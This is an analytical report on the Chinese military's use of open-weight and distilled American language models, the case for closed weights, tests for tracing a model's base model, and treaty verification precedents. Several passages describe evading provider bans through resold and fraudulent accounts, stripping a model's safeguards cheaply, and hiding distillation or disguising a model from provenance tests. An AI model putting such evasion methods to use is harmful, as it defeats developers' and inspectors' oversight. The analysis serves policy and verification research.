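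McFaul and Bresnick conclude that the PLA "is deploying" commercial models, but the documents they describe are requests to deploy them. They also write that the PLA is "experimenting", which fits the evidence better.

Suppliers and researchers make bolder claims that need checking. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometers per hour and was said to be powered by DeepSeek. R1 had been out for only a few weeks, so Norinco probably added a DeepSeek model to an existing vehicle. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, while human planners would need 48 hours. That is about five thousandths of a second per scenario, roughly the time a good gaming card takes to produce one token with a small model. Unless the university ran a great many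 copies of the model at once, conventional simulation software must have done most of the computation. The reported speed also doesn't show whether the assessments were right.

*An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, published by China: Technosphere, summarizes similar claims by DataExa about its Tianji model. DataExa says that one theater command uses Tianji to plan ammunition transport, and that a joint operations center cut the whole process of assessing a threat, assigning a target and judging the damage to eight seconds. In a real attack, the weapon would usually take longer than that just to reach its target, so the figure must describe a simulation or only the computing time. The ammunition claim is easier to believe, but it too comes from the company that sells the product.

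The clearest account of actual use comes from a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters. In May 2025 he told Chinese media that his team was using DeepSeek, and he praised its potential for aeronautical research. He had no product to sell, and his team's work was directly military. But the team was using the model for research at a state company, which is different from a PLA unit relying on a model in an operation.

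## Whether keeping weights closed would have prevented it

The PLA can now choose among strong Chinese models, so it would lose little if American companies stopped publishing weights today. It had fewer choices in early 2023, and Meta's critics argue that Llama gave Chinese military researchers a start they could not otherwise have had. Whether they are right depends on what else the researchers could have used. It also depends on how much of a closed model's abilities people can copy just by sending it questions, because Chinese military researchers have learned from closed American models too.

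### The case against open release

In 2024 Cheung argued that ChatBIT exposed the problem with a "trust-based approach", in which a developer publishes a model and relies on strangers to obey the license. Cheung called the license terms "paper tigers" and wrote that adapted versions of Llama were improving China's defense capabilities. A week later John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, responded to Cheung's article by accusing the Chinese Communist Party of "weaponizing our open-access technology" and calling for a reassessment of how the United States protects its lead (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2024). *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, criticizes international forums on AI for paying too little attention to the military use of open models.

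The committee describes ChatBIT as a platform that supports the PLA with real-time intelligence, and Cheung writes of improved defense capabilities. Both claims go beyond the published record, which consists of experiments and designs.

The narrower claim that Llama saved the researchers a lot of work is easier to defend. Meta spent 135,168 chip-hours training the 13-billion-weight version of the first Llama, which at $2 an hour would cost about $270,000, before salaries, data preparation and failed runs. ChatBIT's developers got the trained model for free. A saving like that could decide whether a university team with a city research grant can do the project. $270,000 is a minor expense for a state arms manufacturer like Norinco, and the larger saving there was probably the time of engineers who knew how to train such a model.

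### What Meta and others replied

In the full statement, which Meyer quotes, Meta dismissed the importance of one outdated model partly because China was "already investing more than $1 trillion" to overtake American technology. That figure covers technology in general, so it is weak evidence about language models. Meta's other argument, that Chinese companies were releasing open models just as fast, was stronger. Zhipu released a 6-billion-weight ChatGLM in March 2023, less than three weeks after Meta announced Llama. Baichuan followed with a 13-billion-weight model that July, and Alibaba with a 72-billion-weight Qwen in November. When the ChatBIT article appeared, a Chinese model the same size as ChatBIT had been available for 11 months.

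Keeping Llama's weights closed would not have kept its design from Chinese companies, because Meta had described the architecture (the arrangement of layers and calculations) in a public paper. In November 2023 the Chinese company 01.AI acknowledged that its Yi models used that architecture, though it had trained the weights itself.

William Hannas, the lead analyst at CSET, told Pomfret and Pang that he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar", because China's best scientists collaborate too much with America's. CSET had found 370 Chinese institutions whose researchers had published on general AI. With these people and the ideas they share, China would likely have built comparable models without Llama's weights, but Hannas's argument does not show how soon.

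The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) considered the 13-billion-weight Llama too weak to worry about, and noted that DeepSeek-V2.5 already rivaled a much larger Llama 3 model on most tests. But it warned that Meta's plan to keep publishing better models could one day let China catch up suddenly. The foundation expected limits on chip sales to widen the American lead in the meantime, which would make each American release more valuable to China. So far the lead has not clearly widened. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* estimates that China has lagged by an average of about seven months since 2023, and the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee warned in November 2026 that the United States can no longer safely assume even a six-month lead in cybersecurity.

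### How distillation works

A developer that keeps its weights closed still sells the model's answers, and other people can train on those. This is distillation, and for a language model it usually goes as follows:

1. The team chooses a task and collects prompts for it, such as several thousand pieces of computer code that need a description.
2. It sends the prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It may ask for several answers to each prompt, or for the reasoning as well as the conclusion.
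3. It discards or corrects the bad answers.
4. It fine-tunes a smaller model, called the student, on the prompts and the remaining answers.
5. It tests the student on new prompts and installs it on its own machines. From then on it does not need the teacher.

In the fourth step, the training program usually minimizes

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

for each answer. Here p₁ is the probability that the student gives to the first token of the teacher's answer, p₂ is the probability it gives to the second token after seeing the first, and so on through all n tokens. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, using natural logarithms. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.7. The student gradually becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

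Toner (2026) notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Their student model learned from the probabilities the teacher model gave to every possible answer, which carry more information than the answer alone. A customer of a hosted language model usually sees only the model's answer, so a student model trained on it needs more examples.

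A project can still be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They used another OpenAI model to translate the answers, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and trained a 72-billion-weight Qwen model on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

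Some teams also improved the data by hand. Researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They collected eight responses to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones, according to Cheung (2026), *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

### What Chinese military researchers distilled

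In a July 2026 report carried by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents on distillation. Cheung had analyzed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found another two dozen military-linked cases.

The total overstates how much leaked from American models, because armies also distill their own. A 2024 paper from the National University of Defense Technology describes shrinking an image-processing model so that a drone can analyze live video without a communications link. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences distilled a target-recognition model to run on tactical hardware in a simulated naval operation. Reuters does not name an American teacher model in either case. It also reports that researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program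 that classifies text for social media monitoring. Cheung adds that some Chinese researchers study ways to hide the signs that one model has learned from another.

The clearest military example comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Reuters calls it an intelligence and cyberwarfare unit, while Cheung thinks its number may mean it belongs to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is about developing a program that describes a piece of computer code in a sentence, so that other programmers can follow it. ChatGPT does this well, but the programmer has to send the code to an outside company, which many organizations cannot accept.

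The unit therefore had GPT-3.5 write sample descriptions and used those descriptions to train an open-source model with 350 million weights. At two bytes per weight, that model takes up 0.7 gigabytes, less than many phone apps. You et al. report that it is comparable to GPT-3.5 at this task. According to Cheung, they found no significant differences in the accuracy, completeness or concision of the summaries.

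Reuters reports that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military code. That seems unlikely, because the unit wanted to avoid sending secret code to OpenAI, and the abstract does not mention military code. More likely, GPT-3.5 described ordinary code and only the finished student model was meant for sensitive code. An earlier paper by other researchers describes the same method in nearly the same words, with a model of the same size.

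OpenAI never published GPT-3.5's weights, but a PLA unit still got a model that reproduced one of its skills, writing one-sentence descriptions of code, and could run on an isolated network. This is the best evidence that keeping Llama's weights closed would not have stopped the PLA from drawing on American models. But the skill is narrow, and a model limited to it could not brief an officer on a foreign laboratory, as ChatBIT was supposed to do.

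### What each route delivers

| | Downloaded weights | Distillation from a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What the team receives | The whole model | Answers to use as training data |
| Abilities gained | Everything the model can do | Mostly the tasks the answers cover |
| Starting point | The download itself | A separate student model, often open-weight |
| Models within reach | Only published or leaked ones | Any model the team can get an account for |
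| Developer's chance to notice | Almost none | Some while the team collects answers, almost none later |
| Use on an isolated network | Yes | Yes, after training |

Toner also says that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reprints a comment by Trevor Koverko, a cofounder of the data company Sapien, who describes distillation as "transferring selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system".

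The gain from training on another model's output can be modest, even when that model is strong. *SolAgent* (2026) describes a system that used Claude and GPT-5 models to write programs in Solidity, a language for blockchain software. Its developers trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on the results, and it then matched a Qwen model four times its size while needing much less memory. But both models got only 1.31 percent of the tasks right on the first attempt.

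Distillation also depends on open weights, since the team needs a student model it can change. If nobody had published weights, Unit 96941 would have had to train its small model from scratch. That would have been feasible for a model with 350 million weights, but much harder for the 72-billion-weight student in Shanghai.

### How well developers can guard their servers

Anthropic told Reuters that it does not sell access to Claude in China and monitors for violations, but the North University of China used Claude. ASIS International quotes a committee report that found sellers on the Chinese shopping site Taobao openly offering resold accounts and copies of the service. The top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions. When Anthropic bans accounts in a distillation campaign, others replace them within hours, according to Just Security.

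The companies do catch large campaigns. ChinaTechNews reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy office worker could easily reach, so Anthropic had to notice the pattern across accounts. A military laboratory that wanted only 5,000 answers could collect them at the same pace in a week with 28 accounts, which would leave Anthropic a much smaller pattern to find.

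Still, unlike Meta with ChatBIT, Anthropic could count the exchanges, close accounts and complain to the US government with evidence. Closed weights make copying slower and riskier, and they give the developer a record of some of the copying.

Officials and researchers disagree about how much distillation has helped China overall. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Toner also thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor, and Cheung calls its role "not decisive". The military papers do not resolve this disagreement, because they can appear a year or two after the work and leave out secret projects.

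### Export controls on weights

American export law did not prevent ChatBIT. The Export Administration Regulations require licenses for sending sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge abroad, but they exclude unclassified technology and software that is "published", meaning that the public can obtain it, for example from an open website, without restrictions on passing it on. Meyer notes that open-source encryption software depends on the same condition. Llama 2's license restricts what people do with the model but lets them redistribute it, so Llama 2 probably qualifies. The first Llama is a harder case because Meta vetted the recipients. In any case, the regulations contained no specific control on model weights in 2023.

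President Biden's executive order of October 2023 led the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. In July 2024 the department's NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the report is now mostly of historical interest, but its main test is still useful. NTIA compared the risk from an open model with the risk from what people could already get elsewhere. By that test, ChatBIT's base model added little risk by mid-2024.

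In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its first control on model weights as part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule best known for limiting chip sales. The control covered closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It left out open-weight models, whose benefits the department judged to outweigh their risks for the time being. A company would have needed a license to send a covered model's weights to a Chinese customer, and the department would normally have refused one. But the company could have posted the same weights online, where that customer could download them. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

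Even a version that covered open weights would not have applied to Llama. Training the 13-billion-weight model took about 7.8 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵, was also below it.

After the ChatBIT story, Michael McCaul wanted the export controls in a bill named the ENFORCE Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the bill would have authorized controls on models that make weapons of mass destruction substantially easier to develop, and Meta lobbied against it. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. A control aimed at such weapons probably would not have stopped Meta from publishing a small language model.

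Several proposals from 2026 are aimed at distillation instead. Just Security suggests acting in three phases:

- The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology.
- The president would then bar American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and impose sanctions on people who ran the distillation campaigns.
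- If the companies continued, the government would freeze their assets and cut them off from American business.

None of these steps would stop an American company from publishing weights. They might also have a limited effect on the Chinese companies. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but it leads among open-weight models in cyber operations, so the listing did not keep it from competing, though it might have done better without it. A Chinese legal scholar cited by Cheung has proposed that Beijing instead let Chinese developers distill foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies object.

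### What restricting release would cost

An American restriction would leave foreign developers free to publish, and many users would switch to their models. A similar shift has already happened without a law. *Meta changes course on open-source AI as China pushes ahead* (Jiang, 2025) reported that Meta would be more "careful" about open releases, while Chinese companies embraced them. In November 2026 the two House committees found that Chinese open-weight models were widespread in the American economy, and that the United States had no open alternative that could compete on price and performance.

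The committees worry that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that companies will find them hard to replace. They compare the models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove. Their first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". The Select Committee earlier blamed an American open model for helping the PLA, and now worries that American companies depend on Chinese ones. The two concerns are compatible, but a ban on American open weights would increase that dependence.

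Keeping weights closed would also hinder independent researchers. The Foundation for American Innovation credits Llama with letting them study how models work and how to make them safer. The American armed forces would lose less than civilians, because an American company could still give its weights privately to the government.

Keeping weights closed helps most when a model has dangerous new abilities. The House committees cite an American developer's report that Zhipu's September 2026 model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and the committees estimate that removing its safeguards takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Withholding Mythos Preview gave software companies about five months to find and repair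 weaknesses before a comparable model was free to everyone, but it did not prevent that model's release. The comparison comes from one of Zhipu's competitors and covers a single skill, so five months is a rough guide at best.

The 13-billion-parameter Llama had no such abilities, so there was no comparable reason to withhold it. The case for keeping weights closed is therefore stronger for a few leading models than for open models in general.

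### Who would have had to wait

If Meta had never released Llama's weights, even to vetted researchers, the ChatBIT team could have used the small ChatGLM almost immediately or Baichuan's 13-billion-weight model from July 2023. The delay would have been about five months at most if the Chinese models had still come out when they did. Competition from Llama may have sped up those releases, in which case the delay would have been longer. However, a model trained on more Chinese text might have given the team a better chatbot.

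The projects that used Llama 2 would probably have lost even less time. Alibaba released its 72-billion-weight Qwen about four months after Llama 2. Norinco's researchers presented their plan for the 70-billion-weight Llama nine months after Qwen's release, and AVIC's article on radar jamming appeared later still. Norinco and AVIC also had the money to train a modest model of their own, so keeping weights closed would have hindered university teams and small contractors most.

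Armies in countries without strong AI companies would have had to wait for a foreign developer to publish something similar. Today that developer is likely to be Chinese. The House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it restricted access, those armies could lose their best free option, while the PLA could still get the models at home.

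## Whether an outsider can tell which base model a military system uses

A treaty could regulate models derived from open-weight ones, for example by requiring armies to declare which base models they use. To check a declaration, an inspector has to identify the base model. The derived model's name is a poor guide because anyone can rename a downloaded file. Researchers have developed two kinds of test that do not rely on names. An inspector who has the model's weights can compare them with those of a suspected base model and look for similarities that independent training would not produce. An inspector without the weights can send both models the same prompts and check whether their answers match more often than those of unrelated models do.

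### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares two models' weights and has a known rate of false alarms. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the inspector tries to disprove, is that the two models began training from separate sets of random weights. That assumption is false if one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, because the two share a starting point.

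The test exploits an accident of training. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units, and the random starting weights largely determine which unit takes on which role. Fine-tuning changes the units slightly but leaves them in their positions. Two models with separate starting weights may develop similar units, but have no reason to put them in the same positions. The test has five steps:

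1. The inspector takes the corresponding weight matrix from the same layer of both models. Each row holds the weights of one unit.
2. A program gives every unit in the first model a partner in the second, choosing the pairs so that partners are as similar as possible overall.
3. The program calculates how well the partners' positions agree.
4. It converts the result to a p-value, the probability of agreement at least that close if the null hypothesis is true.
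5. It repeats this for every layer and combines the p-values.

The formula in the third step is

r = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₕ²) / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units in the layer and d₁ is the distance between the first unit's position and its partner's. If every partner is in the same position, r is 1. If the partners are scattered at random, r is close to 0. Five units would line up perfectly by chance once in 120 tries, and ten units once in 3.6 million. With thousands of units, even a partial match is very strong evidence.

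Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the architecture of the 7-billion-weight Llama. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. An inspector who calls a pair related only when the p-value is below 0.001 will be wrong about roughly one independent pair in 1,000. This guarantee requires an assumption about how the developer trained the base model but none about the suspect model, so the inspector does not have to trust the army. There is no similar guarantee against missing a related pair.

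The test could probably show which version of Llama ChatBIT used. It found no sign of a shared origin between the first Llama and Llama 2, and it linked a later version of Vicuna, but not an earlier one, to Llama 2. However, running the test requires ChatBIT's weights. The test also cannot show which of two related models was derived from the other, or whether both came from a common ancestor instead.

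### Comparing outputs

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) cites the reported military use of Llama as an example of the problem it addresses. Its test needs only a model's answers. The inspector sends the same short, random prompts to the suspect model and its suspected base, and records the first token each produces. The prompts exclude phrases such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way.

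Models can agree often without one being the other's parent. In one collection, the two most similar pretrained models chose the same token for 64 percent of the prompts. The inspector therefore also needs control models, which have similar abilities but are known not to be the suspect's ancestors. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the suspected base no more often than with the control. The usual statistic for comparing two such shares is

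z = (μ − μ₁) / √(2m(1 − m)/T)

- μ is the share of prompts on which the suspect agrees with the suspected base.
- μ₁ is the share on which it agrees with the control.
- m is the average of those two shares.
- T is the number of prompts.

For example, suppose the suspect model agrees with the base model on 45 percent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40 percent. Then z is 3.9, and if the null hypothesis were true, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in 22,000 tries. With 300 prompts, the same percentages would give a z of 1.2, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in nine tries. The inspector has to reject the null hypothesis for every control, using stricter thresholds when there are more controls, to keep the overall risk of a chance error at 5 percent.

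Nikolić and colleagues tested two collections of over 600 models combined, none with more than 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the real relationships, and 90 to 95 percent of those it reported were real. With more prompts, it found more relationships but also produced more false matches.

A treaty inspector should expect worse results, because most models in these collections were derivatives. Suppose instead that 10 of 100 military systems use a particular base model, and that the test detects 85 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would correctly flag eight or nine systems and wrongly flag four or five, so about a third of the flagged systems would not use that base model.

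Good controls would also be hard to find. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of correct matches fell to 55 percent in one collection and below 10 percent in the other, which included specialized medical and coding models. The best controls for a military model would be other military models with known origins, and few of those are public.

### After fine-tuning, compression and distillation

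Ordinary fine-tuning barely affects the weights test. Zhu and colleagues traced Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2 even though Llemma's developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Meta used for Llama 2. If ChatBIT's dialogues averaged 500 tokens, its fine-tuning used about a 15,000th as many tokens as Llemma's additional training.

Chinese developers who adapted early Llama often changed its vocabulary. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, gave a small Qwen model an entirely new vocabulary and retrained it. They then compared its weights with the original's, using a test that looks at the numbers representing each token. The test found no significant link after 1.6 billion tokens of retraining but an overwhelming one after 3.3 billion, because the new numbers needed some training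 before they resembled the old ones.

Some kinds of compression interfere with identification more than others. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test based on how models refuse requests and applies it to 76 derivatives. The test worked much better after quantization and LoRA than after pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. Zhu and colleagues designed a second weights test that works on pruned models, and used it to identify the layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 that Meta had kept in a smaller Llama 3.2. This second test also works despite some deliberate attempts to disguise a model, but its false-alarm rate is supported by experiments rather than a proof.

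Some other tests compare the numbers inside the models as they process the same text. These tests can produce false matches because models that learn from similar text come to represent it in similar ways. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven unrelated models and found that every pair had a similarity score between 0.61 and 0.80. One existing method treats models as unrelated only if they score below 0.5, so it would not have identified any of these pairs as unrelated.

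Weights tests cannot detect distillation, because the student model never contained the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher. A weights test on the code-summarizing model from PLA Unit 96941 would not show that it was distilled from GPT-3.5. If the "DeepSeek-70B" that a PLA laboratory wanted was DeepSeek's Llama derivative, the test would link it to Llama but not to DeepSeek.

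Finding the teacher requires other methods. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) compares the student with the base model it started from, so an inspector would have to identify that base model first. A developer can also plant a watermark, a statistical pattern in the text a model writes. In an experiment in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the watermark carried over to the students, and the detector flagged about 80 percent of their texts, compared with about 1.4 percent of texts from students whose teacher had no watermark. But the developer has to add the watermark before releasing the model, so this method cannot help with the copies of Llama already in circulation.

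### Cursor's Composer 2

In March 2026 Cursor, a coding tool made by the American company Anysphere, introduced a model named Composer 2. Users noticed references to Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Outsiders could not have compared the weights, because Cursor runs the model on its own servers, but the leftover references and users' persistent questions were enough to reveal the base model.

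Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as Moonshot's, proportionally far more than Llemma's developers added. A weights test might still have found the link, since Zhang and Goldstein report strong results even for models trained on trillions of additional tokens.

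Cursor has since been more open. It described Composer 2's training in a paper, and the next version, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi's weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. A company has customers to reassure, and Congress can question it. The House investigation into Chinese models began in April 2026 with letters to Anysphere and Airbnb, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

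In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China warn that people can adapt and rename a model and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. They consider such derivatives far harder to trace than equipment. A common standard for naming the underlying model would help American customers, who otherwise depend on someone spotting a stray reference to it. The standard would work because the government can demand records from American suppliers and penalize false labels, which it cannot do to the PLA.

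### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei published the 72 billion weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025). The paper alleged that Huawei had made Pangu by expanding and retraining Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which gave them four curves for each model, running from the first layer to the last. They calculated how closely two models' curves rise and fall together. Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 means the curves have exactly the same shape. Most other pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

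The result is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than a tiny p-value from the test by Zhu and colleagues. The standard p-value for a correlation is valid only if unrelated models score around zero, and here they usually scored well above it. Twelve models are also too few to show how often an unrelated pair would reach 0.93. However, Zhang and Goldstein later found the method 99.6 percent accurate on a standard collection of models. In a separate comparison of 25 models, they list Pangu as a model "of unclear origin".

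Huawei's published code also contained a copyright notice from the Qwen team, according to zhangxinyue (2025). ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, mentions a former employee's claim that Pangu reused elements of Qwen.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day. In a statement quoted by The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also acknowledged referring to other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards. That could explain the copyright notice, because a developer can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing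 the weights, but it does not explain the similar curves. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

Qwen2.5-14B's license allowed Huawei to build on the model if it kept the required notices, so the dispute was mostly about honesty and credit. Huawei could greatly strengthen its case by publishing early versions of Pangu saved during training. Outsiders had the weights of both models, far more than they would have for a secret military system, but Pangu's origin was still disputed.

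### A model on an isolated network

An inspector cannot see the weights or outputs of a model on an isolated network unless the army grants access, which a treaty could require. The weights test by Zhang and Goldstein compares one pair of matrices at a time and runs on modest hardware, so an inspector could bring the relevant parts of public models on a laptop, run the comparison on site and leave with only the p-values. This would protect any secret documents that the military model had memorized. The output test would also reveal fairly little, since the inspector needs only one token in reply to each random prompt.

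The harder problem is that the army could show the inspector one model and use another. The output tests also assume a fairly cooperative owner, which an army with something to hide would not be. Nikolić and colleagues leave out owners who deliberately mask a model's origins, and *Stemma* (2026), which describes a newer test, assumes that the owner does not know the test's prompts. If the inspector finds no match, this shows only that the test did not link the system to any of the models the inspector brought for comparison.

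Outsiders might get the weights without permission. Miqu, a Mistral model, was leaked, and Zhu and colleagues confirmed that it was related to Llama 2. An enemy could also capture laptops or vehicles that carry small models near the front, and run the same test if the files were not encrypted.

Text written by a military system is easier to leak than the system itself. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way to test whether a text came from a particular model or its derivatives. The test can require a lot of text, and the tester has to know the order in which the base model's developer used at least some of its training data. To investigate a Chinese military system built on Qwen or DeepSeek, the tester would have to ask a Chinese company for that information.

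### Papers, purchases and intelligence

Without direct access, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, and a state can restrict most of it.

| Evidence | What it has shown | Weakness | How a state could restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | ChatBIT's abstract names "LLaMA-13B" | Describes an experiment, possibly an old one | Remove model names or forbid publication |
| Patent applications | Several PLA applications name Llama | Applicants list models they may never have used | Keep military applications secret |
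| Purchase requests | PLA units ask for DeepSeek and Qwen | The supplier may deliver something else | Approach chosen suppliers privately |
| Suppliers' advertising | A video showed DataExa's Tianji running on ChatGLM | Companies exaggerate and change models | Forbid suppliers to discuss the work |
| Intelligence | Members of a PLA cyber unit visited Zhipu | Often ambiguous | Tighten security |

A mistake is less likely if a paper, a contract and a former employee all name the same model. But this evidence goes out of date when a supplier changes base models, as DataExa apparently did less than a year after its video.

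Some of the evidence, including the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues studied, has already gone offline. If publication stopped altogether, the PLA would reach fewer new suppliers, and researchers would lose the papers on which they build their careers. A state might still stop publishing if other governments began using the documents to accuse it of breaking a treaty. It could also put misleading model names in public documents, which would disrupt procurement and research less than ending publication and be harder to detect.

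A treaty that relied on published evidence would also be hardest on the armies that disclose the most, because an army that published nothing would appear to comply. The US Army researchers behind TRACLM, for example, stated which models they had built on, so an inspector could check their work by reading it.

Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn what a state does not publish, but their findings are hard to use in a treaty dispute. The House committees could not be sure what the visits to Zhipu meant, even with classified briefings. Even a government with a reliable source inside a military laboratory would have to choose between exposing the source and asking other countries to take its word.

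## What public weights do to a treaty line based on use

Governments already regulate materials that have both civilian and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sorts chemicals by purpose, and nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium. But two recent agreements on AI, from the Council of Europe and the European Union, exclude defense. Published weights fit badly into all of these arrangements, though they weaken a rule that exempts armies much more than one that forbids a particular act.

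### The purpose test for chemicals

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies also used it as a poison gas in the First World War. A treaty could hardly ban it outright, so the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

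The convention's permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, policing and protection against chemical weapons. They also include military purposes that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, so an army may chlorinate its water or burn a toxic rocket fuel. The convention sorts chemicals by use but does not exempt armies, the main group it restrains.

Anyone can claim a peaceful intention, but the condition on quantities makes the purpose test checkable. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the Indian authority for the convention, says the quantity test guards against abuse of the intent test. A waterworks that uses 10 tonnes of chlorine a year and stores 500 would have to explain the surplus, whatever its director intends. Other limits are just as concrete. For example, a plant that unavoidably makes one of the most dangerous chemicals as a by-product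 does not count as a weapons factory if that chemical is at most 3 percent of its output and inspectors can visit.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this model for AI, arguing that it works even when harmful and legitimate uses are hard to tell apart and production is easy to hide. But a chemical inspector who doubts the stated purpose can still weigh the stock and sample the pipes.

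The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a less encouraging precedent. It has a very similar purpose test but no formal verification, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes it as notoriously violated. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons program for years after joining. Quantities also matter less in biology, because a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock. Weights are more like bacteria than chlorine, because one copy is enough to make any number of others.

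### Counting nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Each state declares its material and facilities. The agency then checks that the declarations are correct (the declared material is there) and complete (the state has not left anything out).

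The first check is partly bookkeeping. For each facility and period, inspectors calculate

missing material = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 45, so it should have 105 left. If inspectors measure 103, then 2 kilograms are unaccounted for, perhaps because of measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. Four such years in a row would be alarming, because the total would reach 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

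The agency backs up the accounts with cameras and seals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft AI treaty with notes on precedents, cites over 700 declared facilities, 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

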